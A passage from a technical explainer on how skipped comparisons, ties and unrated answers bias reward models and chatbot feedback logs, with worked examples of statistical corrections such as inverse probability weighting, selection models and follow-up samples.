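| 4 | 4% | 4.96 | 3.58 |

Dropping close calls exaggerates the gap between two responses but never reverses their order. It multiplies small gaps by 2/(1 + e^(−c)), which is 1.46 for c = 1 and approaches 2 as the skip zone widens. It adds about c points to gaps much larger than c. The exaggerated gaps are also slightly inconsistent. Suppose c = 1, A is 1 point better than B, and B is 1 point better than C. The recorded choices then imply two gaps of 1.43, which add up to 2.87, but a direct comparison of A and C implies 2.74. Because a reward model gives each response a single score, it can't match all three gaps and fits a compromise between them.

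In reinforcement learning, multiplying every gap by 1.4 has the same effect as dividing the penalty strength by 1.4. A developer who adjusts the penalty until the results look right may therefore undo much of the exaggeration. A false preference for warmth is harder to remove, because a stronger penalty also weakens the genuine preferences.

### What a tie option preserves

Developers often discard ties they have recorded. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used a set of rules to rank responses to legal questions and kept 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons after dropping the ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues report that Meta discarded pairs of responses that were similar in quality when it developed its Llama 3 language models.

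Under the threshold model, a record of the ties is enough to recover the true gap. With c = 1 and d = 0.5, 1,000 comparisons would yield about 378 choices for A, 182 for B and 440 ties. The log-odds of choosing A rather than B or a tie are d − c = −0.5, and the log-odds of choosing B are −d − c = −1.5. Half the difference is 0.5, the true gap. An analyst who has only the counts for A and B would estimate the gap at 0.73.

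Dropping ties does not distort the estimated gap under a different model, which Davidson proposed in 1970. It adds a tie as a third outcome but leaves the ratio of A's wins to B's wins unchanged, so the choices in pairs that do not tie follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly (*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives the formula). For the same 1,000 comparisons, the true gap would then be 0.73. In both models, ties are most common between equally good responses, but they become rarer at different rates as the gap grows. An analyst who has data on the ties can check which model fits better across many responses.

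In practice, ties cluster in close comparisons. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied pairs of models on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, with at least 200 judgments that were not ties. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs and 21.1% among pairs where the better model won no more than 60% of the decided comparisons. Lee also measured how far each pair was from an even split. At the 10th percentile, this margin was 13.3 percentage points with ties dropped and 10.5 points with ties counted as half-votes. Half-votes always shrink the margin, whatever the ties mean, so this difference does not show which figure is closer to the truth.

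Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, proved that fitted reward gaps shrink when annotators must choose and pick at random on ties. If 30% of the answers for a pair with a true gap of 1 are forced coin flips, the fitted gap is 0.67. Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human data with ties, so they used language models to label ties in an existing dataset. Models trained with a formula that included ties did better than those trained with the standard one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, also model careless annotation as random choice, so a developer may be unable to tell a careless annotator from a careful one who had no preference.

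Some evidence also favors discarding ties. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Chen, Yang and colleagues added pairs of nearly equal quality to DPO training data and labeled the slightly better response as the winner. Translation and summarization were worse than with clear preferences alone. Performance did not drop when they instead labeled these pairs as ties and used versions of DPO that model the probability of a tie. They selected the near-ties using automatic scores, so the results may not apply to ties that people report. Still, the results suggest that discarding a tie is better than recording it as a win, and that modeling it as a tie avoids the harm.

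Some datasets already include ties. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and MultiPref, and counts each tie as half a vote for each response.

Choosing an option such as "I cannot judge this" is different from rating two responses as equally good. If an annotator doesn't know enough about tax to compare two answers, counting their choice as half a vote for each would wrongly pull the answers' scores together. If "skip" is the only option, a skip could mean that the responses were close, or that the annotator lacked the knowledge to compare them, disliked both or was tired. These reasons for skipping bias the fitted score gap between the responses in different ways or not at all.

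A refusal to label can also carry information about the classifier being trained, as in the case Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan analyze. It adds no such information if habits unrelated to the classifier, such as an annotator's general reluctance to answer, could explain the refusals equally well. The gains in their simulations were small. In a test that used real annotators' refusals, their method for choosing which labels to request had lower error than one that considered just the chance of getting an answer, but only at the two largest labeling budgets.

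### When one group of annotators leaves more often

People can also leave a project for reasons unrelated to any particular pair. Suppose half the annotators are novices, 70% of whom prefer the more detailed of two answers, and half are experts, 30% of whom prefer it. Overall, preferences are evenly split. The novices complete 80% of their comparisons and the experts 40%, and within each group the skips are unrelated to which answer the person prefers. The detailed answer then wins 57% of the recorded comparisons, and the reward model fits a reward gap of 0.27 instead of zero.

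The general formula gives the same result. People who prefer the detailed answer are mostly novices, so the dataset includes 68% of their choices, compared with 52% for people who prefer the short one. The formula then gives log(0.68/0.52) = 0.27. As with prompt length, the data are MAR only if the developer records each annotator's group, in which case an analyst can reweight the groups. Otherwise, the analyst can't distinguish this result from a real preference for detail.

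Weighting fails if everyone in a group has stopped judging some kinds of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a related problem with two groups of users, one judging how helpful answers were and the other how harmless. When each group judged only its own kind of prompt, all three reward models they tried were less than 55% accurate at predicting what a group would prefer on the other group's prompts. Accuracy improved when the groups' prompts overlapped more. In the simulation, the lack of overlap came from users writing their own prompts. But a project that assigns prompts at random could end up with the same pattern if, for instance, everyone who cares about harmlessness stops answering prompts about weapons.

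To detect this, a developer needs to know which comparisons each person received and which ones they completed. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), detailed logs of how projects assign tasks to annotators are often missing.

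## Methods for correcting missing data and what each assumes

Observed data cannot show why the rest are missing, so every correction method needs an added assumption or more data. Statisticians developed most of these methods for surveys and medical studies. For the log of 1,000 chatbot answers with 12 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, several methods estimate the positive share at 23%, the same as the raw average, while a few can recover the true 60%.

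### Complete-case analysis and multiple imputation

Complete-case analysis drops every item that has a missing value and analyzes the rest. Developers do this when they average the ratings they have or train a reward model on completed comparisons. The average is generally unbiased only if the data are missing completely at random (MCAR).

Regression on complete records needs a weaker assumption. For most regression models, the coefficients stay unbiased if the chance that a record is complete does not depend on the outcome, given the predictors in the model (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019, *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*). This can hold even when data are MNAR. Suppose a developer studies how annotators' expertise affects their scores, and novices often leave the expertise question blank. Expertise is then MNAR, but if the novices who left it blank score answers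 the same way as other novices, the complete records still show the right relationship.

Multiple imputation fills the gaps instead. The analyst fits a model that predicts the missing values from the observed ones, draws a random plausible value for each gap, and repeats the draws to make m completed datasets. The final estimate is the average of the m separate estimates, and its variance is

total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

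W is the average of the m estimated variances, and B is the variance of the m estimates. B measures the uncertainty due to the missing values.

Most imputation software assumes MAR, so in the expertise example it would introduce a bias that the complete records don't have. In the ratings log, it would return 23% again. Hughes and colleagues point out that if only the outcome has missing values and no other variable helps to predict it, the incomplete records contain no information about the regression coefficients, so imputation just adds noise.

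Imputation is more useful when the log has a good stand-in for the missing value. Hughes and colleagues cite research that used national exam results at age 16 to help fill in missing IQ scores at age 15. For a chatbot, a stand-in might be whether the user asked the same question again a minute later. Including it makes the missing at random (MAR) assumption more plausible, but users who repeat a question without leaving a rating may still differ from those who repeat it and leave one.

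### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) counts each recorded item 1/propensity times. Writing π for the propensity, the estimated average is

Σ (Y / π) ÷ Σ (1 / π), with both sums over the recorded items

In the earlier example with prompt lengths, annotators labeled 450 of 500 short comparisons and 150 of 500 long ones. The new model won 270 of the labeled short comparisons and 60 of the labeled long ones. The propensities are 0.9 and 0.3, so the weighted wins are 270/0.9 = 300 and 60/0.3 = 200. The total is 500 wins out of 1,000 comparisons, which gives the correct win rate of 50%.

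A developer can weight a reward model's training loss in the same way. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Raja and Vats, 2025) does this for a ranking loss with the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, to correct for which items a recommender system showed its users. In the example where annotators skipped 80% of technical prompts, counting each remaining technical comparison five times would return the fitted value of warmth from 0.64 to 0.

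The method depends on knowing the propensities. For the ratings log, they are 2% for satisfactory answers and 10% for unsatisfactory ones, and dividing by them gives 12/0.02 = 600 satisfactory answers and 40/0.10 = 400 unsatisfactory ones. But the developer knows only from the log that users rated 5.2% of all answers, and weighting every rating by 1/0.052 leaves approval at 23%.

Small propensities make inverse-propensity-weighted estimates unstable even under MAR. Suppose 900 comparisons concern ordinary topics and 100 concern weapons, and annotators complete 90% of the ordinary ones and 1% of the weapons ones. The dataset then has about 810 ordinary comparisons and one weapons comparison, which gets a weight of 100. That one annotator's choice moves the estimated win rate by 10 points. The effective sample size, (Σ weights)² ÷ Σ (weights²), is a common measure of this loss of precision.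 Here it is about 91, so the 811 records are roughly as informative as 91 equally weighted ones. There is also a 37% chance that annotators complete no weapons comparisons, in which case weighting cannot correct for their absence.

Errors in the estimated propensities matter most when the propensities are small. Estimating a propensity as 0.5% when it is really 1% doubles the item's weight. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate less variable but brings back some of the bias. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, advise against deleting the heavily weighted items, because they are the best evidence about what is missing.

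Inverse-probability weighting (IPW) requires a model only of the chance that a record is complete, whereas imputation requires a model of the distribution of everything missing. But imputation is usually more precise. *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* (Seaman, White and colleagues, 2012) describes a hybrid that imputes isolated gaps and uses weights for larger blocks of missing data. An annotation project could impute the occasional blank on a rating form and weight the completed forms to account for annotators who abandoned theirs.

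### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation uses a prediction model and a propensity model together. With m(X) for the predicted value of an item, the estimate is the average over all items, recorded or not, of

m(X) + (R / π(X)) × (Y − m(X))

The second part is zero for missing items. For recorded items, it is the prediction error, weighted by 1/propensity.

If the prediction model is right, its errors average zero for every kind of item, so wrong weights do no harm. If the propensity model is right, the weighted errors estimate how far off the predictions are across all the items, and adding them removes the mistake. The comparisons of short and long prompts show both cases:

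| Predicted win rate (short, long) | Propensity used (short, long) | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% (right) | 0.6, 0.6 (wrong) | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 55%, 55% (wrong) | 0.9, 0.3 (right) | 55% | −5 points | 50% |
| 55%, 55% (wrong) | 0.6, 0.6 (wrong) | 55% | 0 | 55% |

Doubly robust estimates can be biased when both the missingness model and the prediction model are wrong. In a simulation by Kang and Schafer where both models were slightly wrong, the standard doubly robust estimate did worse than the prediction model alone.

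Doubly robust estimation also doesn't correct the bias in MNAR data, because both of its models use only X and its guarantee assumes that X explains the missingness. For the ratings log, the prediction is 23% for every answer and the propensity is 5.2%. Both fit the log perfectly, but the doubly robust estimate is still 23%.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies doubly robust estimation to a problem other than missing labels. It estimates how often people would prefer a new model's responses to those of the reference model that wrote the responses in the dataset. The estimate is reliable if either the preference model or the estimate of the reference model is correct. The method weights each response by the new model's probability of writing it divided by the reference model's probability. This corrects for which responses the reference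 model tended to write, but not for skipped comparisons, since every comparison in the paper's setup has a label. If annotators skip more often when they prefer the curt answer, the labels that are supposed to correct the preference model are already skewed.

### Selection models

The economist James Heckman's selection model, from 1979, drops the MAR assumption and models the recording and the judgment together:

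recorded if a + bX + cZ + u > 0

judgment = α + βX + ε

The term u stands for unmeasured influences on whether a judgment enters the data, and ε for unmeasured influences on the judgment itself. The model assumes that u and ε are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, the data are MAR. In the ratings example, ρ would be negative, because the unmeasured influences that make users less satisfied also make them more likely to rate.

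Among recorded items, ε averages ρσλ instead of zero, where σ is the standard deviation of ε and λ is a known function of a + bX + cZ that increases as recording becomes less likely. An analyst can estimate λ from which items are missing and include it as an extra predictor, which removes the selection effect from the other coefficients.

Z is a variable that affects recording but not the judgment. Without one, λ depends only on X and is often nearly linear in X, so the model can hardly separate selection from the ordinary effect of X. The estimate then depends on the exact shape of the normal curve. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that Heckman's model can technically be used without Z but may then perform poorly. Omitting Z mattered less in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*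 (2026), where adding such a variable changed the estimated correlation by only 0.04 to 0.05 for two survey questions with 80% of the answers missing.

The best candidate for Z is a randomly assigned reward for responding, as long as the reward doesn't change what people say. Suppose the chatbot's developer offers a reward for rating a second random set of 1,000 answers, and this raises the rating rates to 10% for satisfied users and 20% for dissatisfied ones. The second log has 60 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, so recorded approval is 43% instead of 23%. The reward can't have improved the answers, so the difference shows that recorded approval is biased.

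The two logs alone don't give the true rate, because they supply four counts and there are five unknowns: the satisfactory share and four rating rates. A selection model replaces the four rating rates with two thresholds for rating and one correlation. The counts can generally determine the four remaining unknowns, but no data are left to test the assumption of normality. Morandi and Viswanathan's correction for chatbot ratings is also a kind of selection model, but it uses prior beliefs about the rating rates instead of a reward.

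In a survey in rural South Africa, only 45% of women agreed to an HIV test in 2010, and 27% of those tested were positive. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* (McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen, 2018) estimates HIV prevalence among women at 28% using imputation, which assumes the data are missing at random (MAR), and at 35% to 37% using selection models. The selection models rely on two variables assumed to affect whether a woman tested but to be unrelated to her HIV status: whether she received a food voucher and which interviewer she met. Neither was assigned at random. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, which also relies on interviewers, describes the assumption that they are unrelated to HIV status as "conceptually untestable" and suggests assigning interviewers randomly in future.

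### Shadow variables

A shadow variable is related to a value that may be missing but, once that value is known, doesn't help predict whether the value is missing. Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, give the example of a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Every child had a parent's report, but some teachers' reports were missing, possibly because of what the teachers would have reported. The parent's report could serve as a shadow variable because parents and teachers tend to agree about a child and, given the teacher's own assessment, the parent's opinion probably doesn't affect whether the teacher returns the form.

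The language-model verdicts used earlier to recover the true 60% were a shadow variable, because their error rates were the same for rated and unrated conversations. When the outcome and the shadow variable are both yes-or-no, there are five unknowns and five independent quantities in the data, so a unique solution exists. If the outcome has three or more levels, a yes-or-no shadow variable isn't enough without further assumptions.

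The result is quite sensitive to the assumption. In that example, the model marked conversations as resolved for 75% of satisfied raters and 25% of dissatisfied raters. Suppose it marks only 65% as resolved for satisfied users who left no rating, perhaps because they write shorter messages that are harder to interpret. The model would then mark 50% of unrated conversations as resolved instead of 56%, and the estimate would fall from 60% to 48%. The estimate would be even more sensitive if the model were less accurate, because the calculation divides by the difference between the 75% and the 25%, which would then be smaller.

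Doubly robust estimation can work for MNAR data if there is a valid shadow variable. Miao and colleagues' version still requires the analyst to model correctly how the odds of a value being recorded change with the value itself. If that model is correct, the method still works when one of the two remaining models is wrong.

### Pattern-mixture models and tipping points

A pattern-mixture model describes recorded and missing items separately and states how they differ. The simplest version adds a shift, δ, to the average of the missing items:

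overall average = f × (recorded average) + (1 − f) × (recorded average + δ)

As before, f is the share recorded. The data contain no information about δ, so analysts try a range of values to find the tipping point, the value at which the conclusion changes. This is called a sensitivity analysis.

For the ratings log, f is 5.2% and the recorded average is 23.1%. Suppose the question is whether most of the 1,000 answers were satisfactory.

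| Shift for unrated answers | Satisfactory among unrated | Satisfactory overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (MAR) | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| +10 points | 33.1% | 32.6% |
| +20 points | 43.1% | 42.0% |
| +28.4 points | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| +38.9 points | 62.0% | 60.0% |

The tipping point is 28.4 points. The true shift is larger, at 38.9 points, because dissatisfied users rated 10% of the time and satisfied users only 2%. A developer who dismissed a 28.4-point shift as implausible would therefore wrongly conclude that most answers were bad. For patients' health questionnaires, *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* recommends judging the tipping point against the smallest difference that matters to patients, rather than a fixed threshold. With chatbot ratings, the developer should also work out what rating behavior would produce such a shift.

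Shifts can differ between groups. *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* varied them by self-reported HIV status and added them to imputed values, so that the final intervals also reflected sampling error. Differing shifts matter when comparing two versions of a chatbot. For the update that raised recorded approval from 23.1% to 37.5%, the new version stays ahead if the shift is the same for both. The lead disappears if the old version's shift is about 15 points larger, which could happen if the update changed which users leave ratings.

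### Follow-up samples

The methods so far try to infer the missing values. A follow-up sample collects some of them. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this in 1946 for mail questionnaires, and *The American Statistician* reprinted an excerpt in 2004 as *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*. The investigator draws a random sample of the people who did not reply and makes a much greater effort to reach them. With n items in all, n₁ recorded at first, n₀ missing, and sample averages ȳ₁ from the recorded items and ȳ₀₁ from the follow-up,

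estimate = (n₁ȳ₁ + n₀ȳ₀₁) / n

The follow-up average stands for all the missing items, and the first round counts only for itself.

For the chatbot, suppose the developer draws 100 of the 948 unrated answers at random and gets the users' verdicts on all of them. If 62 are satisfactory, the estimate is (12 + 948 × 0.62) / 1,000, or 60%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the follow-up, so the 95% margin of error is close to

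1.96 × 0.948 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) = 9 points

The estimate needs no assumption about why users don't rate, but it does require a complete follow-up and follow-up ratings that measure the same thing as the original ones. If the developer's staff rate the 100 answers instead of the users, the result mixes users' satisfaction with the staff's opinion of the answers.

Now suppose the developer can't get verdicts on 30 of the 100, and 43 of the other 70 are satisfactory. The simplest fix is to assume that the 30 are like the 70, which gives an estimate of 59% with a margin of 11 points. Statistical agencies make similar adjustments, and *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* states that these adjustments assume MAR within the follow-up. The 30 may still differ from the 70, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

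Without that assumption, anywhere from 43 to 73 of the 100 may be satisfactory, and the estimate lies between 42% and 70%. Sampling error widens this to about 33% to 79%. The original worst-case bounds ran from 1.2% to 96.0%, so even the incomplete follow-up narrows the range considerably. It also gives a tipping point that people can judge. The estimate stays above 50% if at least 9 of the 30 missing verdicts are positive, and 43 of the 70 verdicts the developer obtained were positive.

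High response rates are possible with enough effort. *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) describes a survey of nurses with response rates of 27% in California and 39% in Pennsylvania. The researchers then randomly selected 1,300 nonrespondents, offered them money and a much shorter questionnaire, and heard from 91% of them. In California, men made up 6.0% of the original respondents and 10.6% of those in the follow-up. Yet both groups gave their hospitals the same average score, so a difference in who responds doesn't always mean that the judgments are biased.

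When there is no bias, a follow-up makes the estimate less precise, because a few hundred people stand in for most of the population. For the hospital scores, the error was more than four times that of the first round alone. Smith notes that nobody could have known this without the follow-up. To limit the expense, the Canadian Social Survey has tried telephoning only a random subsample of nonrespondents (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024, *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*).

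Follow-up requires a list of the missing cases. No such list exists for incidents that nobody reported, so analysts have to use methods such as capture-recapture, which estimates the total number of incidents from the overlap between separate lists.

### A procedure for collecting data

Most of these corrections fail for lack of something that the project could have recorded or randomized at the start. A developer who wants to use them later could do the following:

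1. Log every item when a person first sees it, with the annotator or user, the time and whether the project asked for a judgment. Skips and abandoned tasks then leave a row with R = 0.
2. Offer reasons for skipping, such as "both are bad", "about equal", "I can't judge this", "I'd rather not look at this" and "no reason given". These skips affect a reward model in different ways.
3. Choose at random which answers to ask about, and keep the replies separate from volunteered ratings. The chance of being asked is then known exactly, though people can still ignore the request.
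4. Vary the reward for answering at random, and compare the judgments at each level.
5. Draw a random follow-up sample from the skipped and unrated items. A complete sample of 100 is usually worth more than a half-complete sample of 300.
6. Keep deleted records in a separate file, with the rule that removed each one.

Raising the reward for everyone is a poor substitute for varying it. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) studied a Norwegian labor-market survey that offered people different chances of winning a card worth $110. Participation rose from 46% with no chance to 52% with the highest chances. Tax and employment records showed that the people drawn in by larger rewards were even less like the nonparticipants than those who would have answered anyway, so higher participation increased the bias. Reminders changed the mix of participants in the opposite direction,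 so there was no single trend from eager to reluctant people that an analyst could extend to those who never answered.

The bias can remain even when results are equal at every reward level, because a reward that doubles both rating rates leaves recorded approval unchanged. The follow-up sample would still reveal the bias.

The procedure requires money and storage, and it can conflict with annotators' right to decline distressing material. An annotator who skips a description of child abuse shouldn't have to explain why, lose pay or face the same item again in a follow-up. Offering extra pay to view it would put the most pressure on those who need the money most. The project should treat that annotator's refusal as final and exclude such skips from both the reward experiment and personal follow-up.

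The uncertainty from skipped comparisons depends on how they are distributed across categories. If annotators decline 4% of all comparisons because they don't want to see the material, leaving those blank gives a worst-case range for the overall win rate that is 4 percentage points wide, which most projects can accept. If they decline half the comparisons about graphic violence, the range for that category is 50 points wide. The developer could send those items to a trained team that has agreed to see such material and has support for doing so. Using the team's judgments for the missing ones assumes that people who are willing to look at graphic violence judge it the same way as people who aren't. Without evidence for that, the developer should publish the wide range.

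## Experiments in which the missing answers are known

A developer can't check a correction method on an ordinary feedback log, because the answers needed for the check are the missing ones. Researchers can instead go back to the same people and collect ratings of randomly chosen items, or they can take a fully labeled dataset, hide some labels according to a rule they choose, and see how well a method recovers them. The best examples of the first approach come from recommender systems. Most of the work on language models uses the second, so its results depend on how closely the chosen rule matches real users' behavior.

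### Songs that listeners chose to rate

LaunchCast was Yahoo! Music's internet radio service. Listeners could give the current song one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what the station played next. In August and September 2006, researchers recruited 35,786 listeners through a link in the player. Each was asked to rate ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000 and presented with 30-second clips. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) compared these ratings with those the same people had given during normal use. Most of the analysis covers 5,400 listeners who had at least ten earlier ratings.

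Listeners gave four and five stars many times less often to the random songs than to the songs they chose themselves. In about 1,700 cases, a listener rated the same song in both sets, and the two ratings mostly agreed. The difference therefore came mainly from which songs people rated, not from a change in how they used the stars.

The researchers also asked listeners about their habits, and 65% said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. The table shows their answers beside the estimated chance that a song of each kind has a recorded rating.

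| Opinion of the song | Listeners who say they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated chance that a rating is on record |
|---|---|---|
| Hate (1 star) | 78% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2 stars) | 64% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3 stars) | 37% | 2.7% |
| Like (4 stars) | 73% | 6.3% |
| Love (5 stars) | 94% | 22.5% |

Listeners say they rate songs they hate about as readily as songs they like, and neutral songs least readily. Yet five-star opinions were 16 times as likely as one-star opinions to be on record. This is probably because the last column also reflects whether the station played the song, and a station tuned to someone's taste seldom plays songs they hate. Chatbot users see every answer they might rate, so their ratings may look more like the middle column, with strong opinions, both positive and negative, overrepresented.

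Marlin and colleagues point out that different rating distributions don't by themselves rule out MAR, because a listener's other ratings might explain which ratings are missing. Their case against MAR rests on both the distributions and the survey answers. The study randomized songs but not listeners. All participants had clicked a link to take part, so people who ignore all requests for feedback are missing from both sets of ratings.

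The researchers also used the random ratings to test how well models predict ratings. They trained models on about 218,000 self-chosen ratings and tested them on 50,000 random ones. A model that assumed MAR was off by 1.21 stars on average, compared with 0.71 for a model that used the recording rates in the table. The researchers had estimated those rates from roughly 4,000 random ratings by just 400 other listeners.

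They then fitted the recording rates along with the rest of the model, using the estimated rates as a prior. This version still did better than the MAR model but did not come close to 0.71, even when they gave the prior a lot of weight. Training appeared to produce a solution in which almost every missing rating was two stars. Two-star ratings had the lowest recording rate, so a missing rating is most probable if the hidden opinion is two stars. The thumbs-up log has the same problem, since several combinations of quality and rating habits fit it equally well. The 4,000 random ratings were more useful than a model of the missingness fitted to 218,000 self-chosen ones.

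### Weighting the self-chosen ratings

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, tested inverse probability weighting (IPW) on the same kind of problem. They first ran a simulation based on 100,000 MovieLens film ratings. They filled in the missing ratings with a model, adjusted the result to a realistic spread of stars, and treated it as the truth. They then revealed about 5% of the ratings. Four- and five-star ratings were the most likely to be revealed, and the probability fell by a factor of four for each star below four, so a one-star rating was 1/64 as likely to be revealed as a four-star one.

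One of their comparisons shows how badly this can mislead an evaluator. Two imaginary systems predict most ratings perfectly. The first predicts five stars for some films that users would give one star, and the second predicts five for the same number of films that users would give four. The first system is worse, with a true average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026. On the revealed ratings alone, the errors are 0.011 and 0.173. The worse system appears far better because almost none of its mistakes are on record. IPW with the correct propensities recovered both true figures. If users seldom rated the very worst answers, a chatbot evaluation would likewise favor the model with the most serious failures.

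In practice the propensities are unknown, so Schnabel and colleagues estimated them from random samples of various sizes. IPW never did worse than the raw average. But this was a fairly easy test, because the simulated chance of observing a rating depended only on its number of stars, exactly as the estimation method assumed.

They also used two sets of real ratings. The first was the Yahoo! Music data, where they set aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the propensities. For the second, they asked 290 online workers to find the coat they most wanted in a simulated shop with 300 coats. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 picked at random. For this set, the researchers estimated propensities without random ratings, using facts about the workers and coats, such as age group, color and whether the shop had promoted the coat. The table gives the mean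 squared error on the random ratings.

| Method | Songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.89 | 1.20 |
| IPW | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Joint model of ratings and missingness | 2.18 | 1.21 |

IPW cut the error by 48% for songs but only 9% for coats. That fits the argument that propensities based on covariates alone correct only the part of the bias those covariates explain, but the coat ratings may also have been less biased to begin with, which could also explain the smaller gain. The joint model, an earlier Bayesian method that allows for MNAR data, did worse than no correction on both datasets, which can happen when such a method models the missingness incorrectly.

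### Randomly choosing whom to ask

The equivalent experiment for a chatbot would pick users at random, collect their ratings of particular answers, and compare these with the ratings that users volunteer. No published experiment seems to have done this with a language-model chatbot.

The closest is an Amazon experiment on a voice assistant. Deng and Murari (2021), in *When a Voice Assistant Asks for Feedback*, randomly divided 50,000 customers into two groups. The assistant occasionally asked one group a question such as "did that answer your question?" after a reply, at a rate below 1%, and never asked the other group. Over eight weeks, the researchers found no reliable difference in how often customers used the assistant, returned the next day or complained unprompted. So occasional questions probably do little harm to a product. But the experiment doesn't show whether the customers who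 answered were more satisfied than those who did not, because it measured how asking affected customers' behavior.

A separate, nonrandomized part of the study suggests that customers answer more often when they are more satisfied. Across 23 combinations of request and question type, the response rate had a correlation of 0.44 with how satisfied customers' replies sounded. Part of this correlation may arise because the researchers classed "stop" as a non-response, and an angry "stop" presumably also sounds dissatisfied. Such a reply is still information about the customer's experience, even though the data show no valid answer.

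Asking people for a rating may also change what they do next. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Online Feedback Requests Are Effective, Even if Ignored*, users who refused to rate a website when prompted were more likely to upgrade to a paid service than users who got no prompt. People who refuse are not a random group, so the request may not explain all of the difference. Still, an experimenter who plans to use later behavior in place of missing ratings should keep a group that is never asked.

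Other chatbot experiments vary how users give feedback. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), 20 people each completed writing tasks with ChatGPT and with a version designed to make feedback easier. Everyone used both, so the study cannot show how volunteers differ from other users.

### Learning preferences from copied answers

When researchers lack random verdicts from real users, they simulate them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, consider a chatbot whose log shows only whether each user copied an answer. Copying suggests approval, but not copying is ambiguous. Users may paste a useful fact into a document but rarely copy any of a conversation they enjoy.

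Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a copy happens only if the user likes the answer and is also "active", meaning ready to show it. This divides answers into four groups:

| Group | User likes the answer | User is active | Log shows a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

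The log identifies only the first group. To estimate the others, ImplicitRM trains two small neural networks on top of a frozen language model. For each prompt and answer, one estimates p, the chance that the user likes the answer, and the other estimates t, the chance that the user is active. Training repeats these steps:

1. Calculate p and t for a batch of answers.
2. Place every copied answer in the positive-active group. Divide each uncopied answer among the other three groups in proportion to (1 − p)t, p(1 − t) and (1 − p)(1 − t).
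3. Hold these shares fixed. Train the first network to predict the share in the two positive groups, and the second to predict the share in the two active groups.

Suppose p is 0.6 and t is 0.5 for an uncopied answer. The three quantities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, so the answer counts as 43% liked and 57% disliked. Under the naive baseline, it counts as 100% disliked.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three public datasets, using helpfulness scores from HelpSteer, GPT-4's overall scores from UltraFeedback, and harm severity from PKU-SafeRLHF. They split each set of scores at the median into good and bad, simulated which good answers users would copy, and hid the labels of all the other answers. The table shows R² on test data with the true labels, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

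| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| ImplicitRM without the positive-passive group | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM did much better than the naive method but only 0.03 to 0.05 better than the best competitor, which differed between datasets. Its average absolute error was not the lowest on HelpSteer or UltraFeedback.

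IPW scored 0.06 on HelpSteer, half the naive score, and about the same as the naive score on UltraFeedback. Doubly robust estimation also scored below the naive method on HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. Wang and colleagues explain that these methods are designed for explicit ratings, so in this test they treated every uncopied answer as bad. Weighting can increase how much a recorded label counts, but it can't correct a wrong label.

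The second row of the table comes from an ablation, a test that removes part of a method to see how much that part contributes. Without the positive-passive group, every uncopied answer counts as 100% disliked, and the formula for training the preference network becomes identical to the naive one. The second network can't affect the preference network, because the language model beneath them is frozen. The ablated version should therefore match the naive method, apart from random variation, but it scores 0.12 to 0.30 higher. That difference is 56% to 80% of ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive method, and it must come from something other than the formula, such as differences in tuning or in when training stopped.

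### What separates liking from copying

Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated group shares equal the true ones. The proof is correct, but it doesn't address the hard part, which is estimating those shares accurately. An analyst needs the true p and t to calculate the true shares, and the log records only how often users copy each kind of answer, which is p × t.

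Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and copy half of the ones they like. They like 90% of conversational answers but copy only a tenth of those. The copy rates are then 30% and 9%. The same rates would result if users copied half of everything they liked, and liked 60% of factual answers but only 18% of conversational ones. A reward model trained on that second explanation would steer the chatbot away from conversation that people enjoy.

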